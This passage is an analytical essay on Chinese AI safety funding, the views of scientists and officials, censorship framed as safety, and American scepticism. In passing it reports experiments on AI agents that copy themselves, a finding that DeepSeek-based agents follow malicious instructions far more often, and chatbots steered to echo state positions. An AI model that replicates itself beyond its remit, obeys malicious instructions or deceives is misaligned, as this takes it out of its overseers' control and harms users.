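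The leadership doesn't always put growth first, however. According to Labenz, regulators kept Chinese companies from launching competitors to ChatGPT for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote the rules. The delay set back a strategic industry. But the rules mainly concerned content, so the episode is better evidence that the leadership will sacrifice some growth for political control than that it will do so to prevent loss of control over AI.

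In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reported that Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view. *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown. The warning came too late to influence the 2026 grant guides, so if officials agree with it, the 2027 guides are the first place where it could affect funding.

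### What 102 Chinese texts reveal about scientists and officials

SemiAnalysis, the firm that counted company safety results, also surveyed 102 Chinese texts about AI. Technical scientists discussed frontier risks or loss of control in about 36 of their 42 texts (86%), while serving officials did so in only 23% of theirs. In 22 of the 42, the scientists made AI development conditional on safety.

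A condition of this kind is stronger than a request for more safety research because it makes development conditional on safety. For example, one scientist might write that nobody should train a self-improving model until people can reliably stop it, while another might want more money for interpretability as development continues.

The percentages count texts, so a passing sentence about loss of control may count as much as a whole article. They also depend on how SemiAnalysis chose the texts, and the results alone don't show whether it sampled at random or picked well-known writing on AI risk. The 86% figure is almost certainly too high for Chinese AI scientists in general, many of whom work on other subjects and may never write about loss of control. Even a random sample of 42 texts would leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points around the share that set conditions.

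The gap between scientists and officials is too wide to be due to chance, but part of it may come from the kinds of text each group writes. For example, an official opening a robot factory has little reason to mention human extinction. The survey's focus on serving officials would also leave out people like Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who helped build CnAISDA and has more freedom to speak.

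If much of the gap is real, it helps explain why papers on frontier safety have multiplied while few funding calls mention alignment. Professors choose the subject of most ordinary grants, but officials have more say over the guides for national programmes.

### The call for a third of research money

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have asked for far more safety funding than the state provides. In October 2023, Chinese and Western researchers met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In a statement reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Andrew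 Yao, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang of BAAI signed it, as did Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua.

NSFC's first call to name alignment came out about two months later. Two of its six topics were alignment and evaluation, but the whole call was worth only 3 million yuan. In the much larger call of November 2024, a quarter of the topics concerned safety in a broad sense and one in 12 included alignment. The three projects on trustworthy science in the 2026 major programme make up 7% of its planned total and are mostly about factual reliability. The state has therefore come close to the scientists' target of a third only in small, specialised calls.

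Other proposals were smaller. According to Sixth Tone, Zhang Ya-Qin suggested in November 2023 that 10% of capital go to AI risks, and Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China, suggested that at least a fifth of researchers work on them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a company could assign a fifth of its researchers to safety and still give them very few processors.

Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who studied interpretability, told Sixth Tone in January 2024 that he spent less than 30% of his working time on safety, partly because he couldn't raise enough money, especially from industry. He thought more researchers would join the field if it offered funding and a path to promotion. Prospects may have improved since then, as NSFC has issued a larger call and ByteDance has created a new safety department.

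Besides asking for money, Zeng has argued for putting safety first. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), published in February, is his conversation with a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and its headline ends "Better slow than sorry". Zeng works for a state academy and runs a city safety institute, so the publication of his views suggests that a scientist can question the priority on speed without being treated as a dissident, but it doesn't mean that officials agree with him.

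### Distrust of American warnings

Chinese researchers who take AI risk seriously may still doubt the motives of Americans who warn about it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Channing Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). To Beijing, a slowdown can look like a way for the leading country to stay ahead, particularly when that country also restricts chip exports.

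Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, made a different objection in a blog post partly translated in Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and expected AI to match him at it within six months to a year. He feared that a few companies would control the best AI and everyone else would be left with weaker systems. He didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share their most capable models, and he wanted advanced AI to be open and cheap.

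Liu thought AI could do harm and called the race to build it cruel, but he believed other companies would keep developing their models even if he stopped. This reasoning supports open release more than it supports alignment research, since his main fear was about who controls AI.

Kyle Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, thinks Chinese leaders are more likely to act on AI safety if they see it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. Chan argues that China's climate policy changed in a similar way in the late 2000s. Energy security alone would not explain that change, because China has worked hard to use less coal despite having plenty of it. Alignment grants with no immediate benefit to industry would be comparable evidence of concern about AI, but so far these grants are small.

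### Safety as diplomacy

Chris McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing uses safety talks to gain access to technology. McGuire led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. His main example is the 2024 government dialogue. He wrote that the American side sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on AI chips.

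McGuire thinks the Chinese government worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. He put the American lead at eight months and expected Beijing to reject any limit that made it harder to catch up. He also pointed to China's long reluctance to accept arms control. American and Soviet leaders signed their first useful agreements within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but Chinese leaders have never been through a comparable shock.

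If McGuire is right, China needs experts who can attend meetings and an institution that can host them, but not an expensive research programme. CnAISDA fits this description well, since it apparently had no staff and its website was only in English in mid-2025. However, the Carnegie Endowment traced the association to concerns among Chinese scientists that went back to the late 2010s, so diplomacy may explain why the government approved it but not why Yao and others wanted it.

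The diplomats' behaviour in 2024 is also weak evidence of what the science ministry funds. Foreign ministries everywhere use meetings to raise grievances, and China's main grievance was about chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a visit to the World AI Conference, describes export controls and the blacklisting of Chinese organisations as the main complaints two years later.

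More recent diplomacy is hard to interpret. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither side agreed to slow down. That outcome is consistent with McGuire's prediction that China would avoid real limits. But Trump had said before the talks that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, so China never had to turn down an American offer of restraint.

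Collections of official statements can't settle the question either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies extreme AI risks, compiled Chinese statements in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) to demonstrate China's willingness to coordinate. A government would make such statements whether it wanted to cooperate or only to look cooperative. The *Qiushi* warning and TC260's guidance for Chinese developers are stronger evidence of concern because their main readers are in China.

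### Political control as safety

The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, argued that the Chinese state puts political control first when it speaks of safety. Its researcher Alex Colville examined standards for generative AI that the internet regulator released in March 2025. The standards require companies to filter training data and test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. They list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity and endangering national security.

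Colville also looked at sample test questions that a body involved in drafting the standards helped write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible risk to national security. They were sold as a supplement to the standards, so they are weaker evidence of what the law requires, but they suggest how companies learn to interpret vague terms.

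Ten of the 17 companies that signed the industry's safety commitments in December 2024 contributed to the standards. Western commentators had read those commitments as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agreed about catastrophic risk. Colville argued that the companies knew about the coming standards when they signed, and that any interpretation of their promise to test models for safety had to take this into account.

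He then questioned three chatbots. When he asked for exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture, models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named none and instead praised the government's work on ethnic cultures. An Alibaba model suggested some, along with government-backed initiatives. He reached the DeepSeek model through an outside provider, so its answer probably came from training and not from a filter on DeepSeek's own website. A few questions can't establish how common such answers are, but the responses show that training a model to follow its developer's values can also serve censorship.

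In *Red Lines*, a 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Daniel Remler called China's system of AI governance "an instrument of political control" and not safety in the Western sense. He cited rules that require AI to reflect socialist values and give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework listed "challenges to existing social order" as a risk.

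The political reading explains much of the regulation, but it doesn't easily explain the research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiments on agents that copy themselves, and its tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen, are of no use to a censor. Labenz made a similar point about Xi's speech in July. He accepted that "loss of control" could partly mean loss of social control but thought this reading was incomplete, since Xi also talked about how people should live alongside machines that think.

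The ambiguity may even help alignment researchers win grants. Calls such as NSFC's first one on alignment are broad enough to cover both political priorities and alignment, so researchers may receive some money that funders would not have given for alignment alone.

### Donors, charity law and jobs

Nick Corvino, writing in ChinaTalk in October 2026, attributed the shortage of independent research to how China funds non-profit work. According to EconoTimes, he wrote that independent safety researchers have "basically no money" and few established full-time jobs. Charities are rare in the field, and firms that sell safety services can only do work that customers will pay for. A researcher who wants to study deception for several years therefore has good reason to join a university or a state laboratory.

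Labenz said almost the whole Western field of AI safety had come from non-profits, where a few people with an unpopular idea could persuade one rich donor to support them for years. He found no equivalent in China, where universities do this work and most researchers follow ordinary academic careers. When he asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues talked over lunch about how likely they each thought a catastrophe was, the professor said they didn't and wondered whether Americans really did.

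China has plenty of charitable money. *Giving China 2024*, a report by Tsinghua's philanthropy institute and Yishan Data, estimated donations of 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. The 6 million yuan in NSFC's topics that name alignment equals about 1/2,400 of those research donations. The report doesn't separate AI safety from other science, so some donors may already fund it. Companies gave more than three-quarters of the total, and safety researchers who want to criticise AI products may find it hard to ask them for money.

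Under China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, a foreign non-profit can fund activities in the country only if it registers an office there or files a temporary activity with a Chinese partner. If it takes the second route, the money must go through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately. The law doesn't ban foreign support for alignment research, but it favours researchers who already belong to an institution that can act as a partner.

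Domestic charities face political limits too. Legislators amended the Charity Law in 2023 so that Article 4 requires charitable work to uphold the Communist Party's leadership. Caixin's *China’s Charity Law Revision Aims to Make It Easier for NGOs* (2023), an article about the response to an earthquake in Sichuan, presented the revision as a way to involve more non-profits. A group that provides earthquake relief is unlikely to challenge the party, but one that criticises how the state uses AI might.

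The limits on advocacy go well beyond charity law. Wang wrote that under Xi, the government has crushed independent organisations and imprisoned human rights lawyers. No independent network of digital rights groups, unions and investigative journalists can openly press the state or large technology companies to change course. Experts can still give advice within limits set by the party. According to Tse, technology and policy circles are closely connected in China's AI centres. These connections may help some experts, such as a professor on a standards committee who wants a new test, to be heard without a public campaign. But a minister who ignores that professor's request for more funding faces no outside pressure.

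The lack of donors makes the state's choices more important, but it can't by itself explain why the state spends little, since governments often pay for research that charities neglect. A Chinese researcher rejected by NSFC has fewer alternatives than a researcher rejected by the US government, who can apply to a foundation. Tsinghua's new safety hub may be an exception, if its organisers were right that no government or university money paid for it.

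### What visitors found and why sceptics doubt it

Tse argues that Chinese concern about AI safety is real. As Labenz summarised the argument on The Cognitive Revolution, China requires companies to test consumer AI products before release, its national standards address catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and its leaders treat AI safety as a matter of national security. A growing number of Chinese scientists also work on the same problems as their Western colleagues. Concordia AI sits on standards committees and advises government bodies, which gives Tse inside knowledge of the system but also a reason to avoid criticising it harshly in public.

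On his 2026 visit, Labenz found evidence of serious research. At the launch of Tsinghua's safety hub, researchers credited earlier work by METR, Apollo Research and other Western organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour. One large Chinese company used an AI agent to produce daily reports on American discussions of AI safety. Labenz also looked for a distinctly Chinese approach to alignment, perhaps based on Confucian thought, and found none. The researchers he met preferred clear rules and reliable obedience.

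The Asia Society's visitors to the same conference reached a less encouraging conclusion, that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a legal obligation and not as a research priority of their own. Several people they met argued that American limits on computing power can undermine safety. This is plausible, since a developer short of chips may cut safety experiments before it cuts training, but it is also convenient for people who want the limits lifted.

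These reports conflict less than they seem to. Labenz found the strongest safety culture among academics, which fits with universities producing most of the papers, whereas the Asia Society was describing developers. Labenz also agreed that Chinese safeguards were weaker than the best American ones, and he considered it a real failing that Chinese companies had not published the risk frameworks they promised at a summit in Seoul. He guessed that they saw setting standards as the government's job. His account is hard to check because his sources were anonymous. Anthropic sponsored the podcast, although he paid for the trip himself.

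The American sceptics rely on different evidence. McGuire judges China by its conduct in negotiations, and Remler by its laws and the behaviour of its models. Remler reported that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is good reason to worry about DeepSeek's safeguards, but it doesn't show whether officials want better ones or how much they would pay for them.

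The two sides disagree most about whether scientists' concern will change what the state does. The evidence for Tse's view would be much stronger if a regulator required developers to test for deception before release, even though this slowed economic growth somewhat and did not help censorship, or if a national grant guide included a large alignment programme. If scientists and party journals keep publishing warnings but the state takes neither step, that would support the sceptics.
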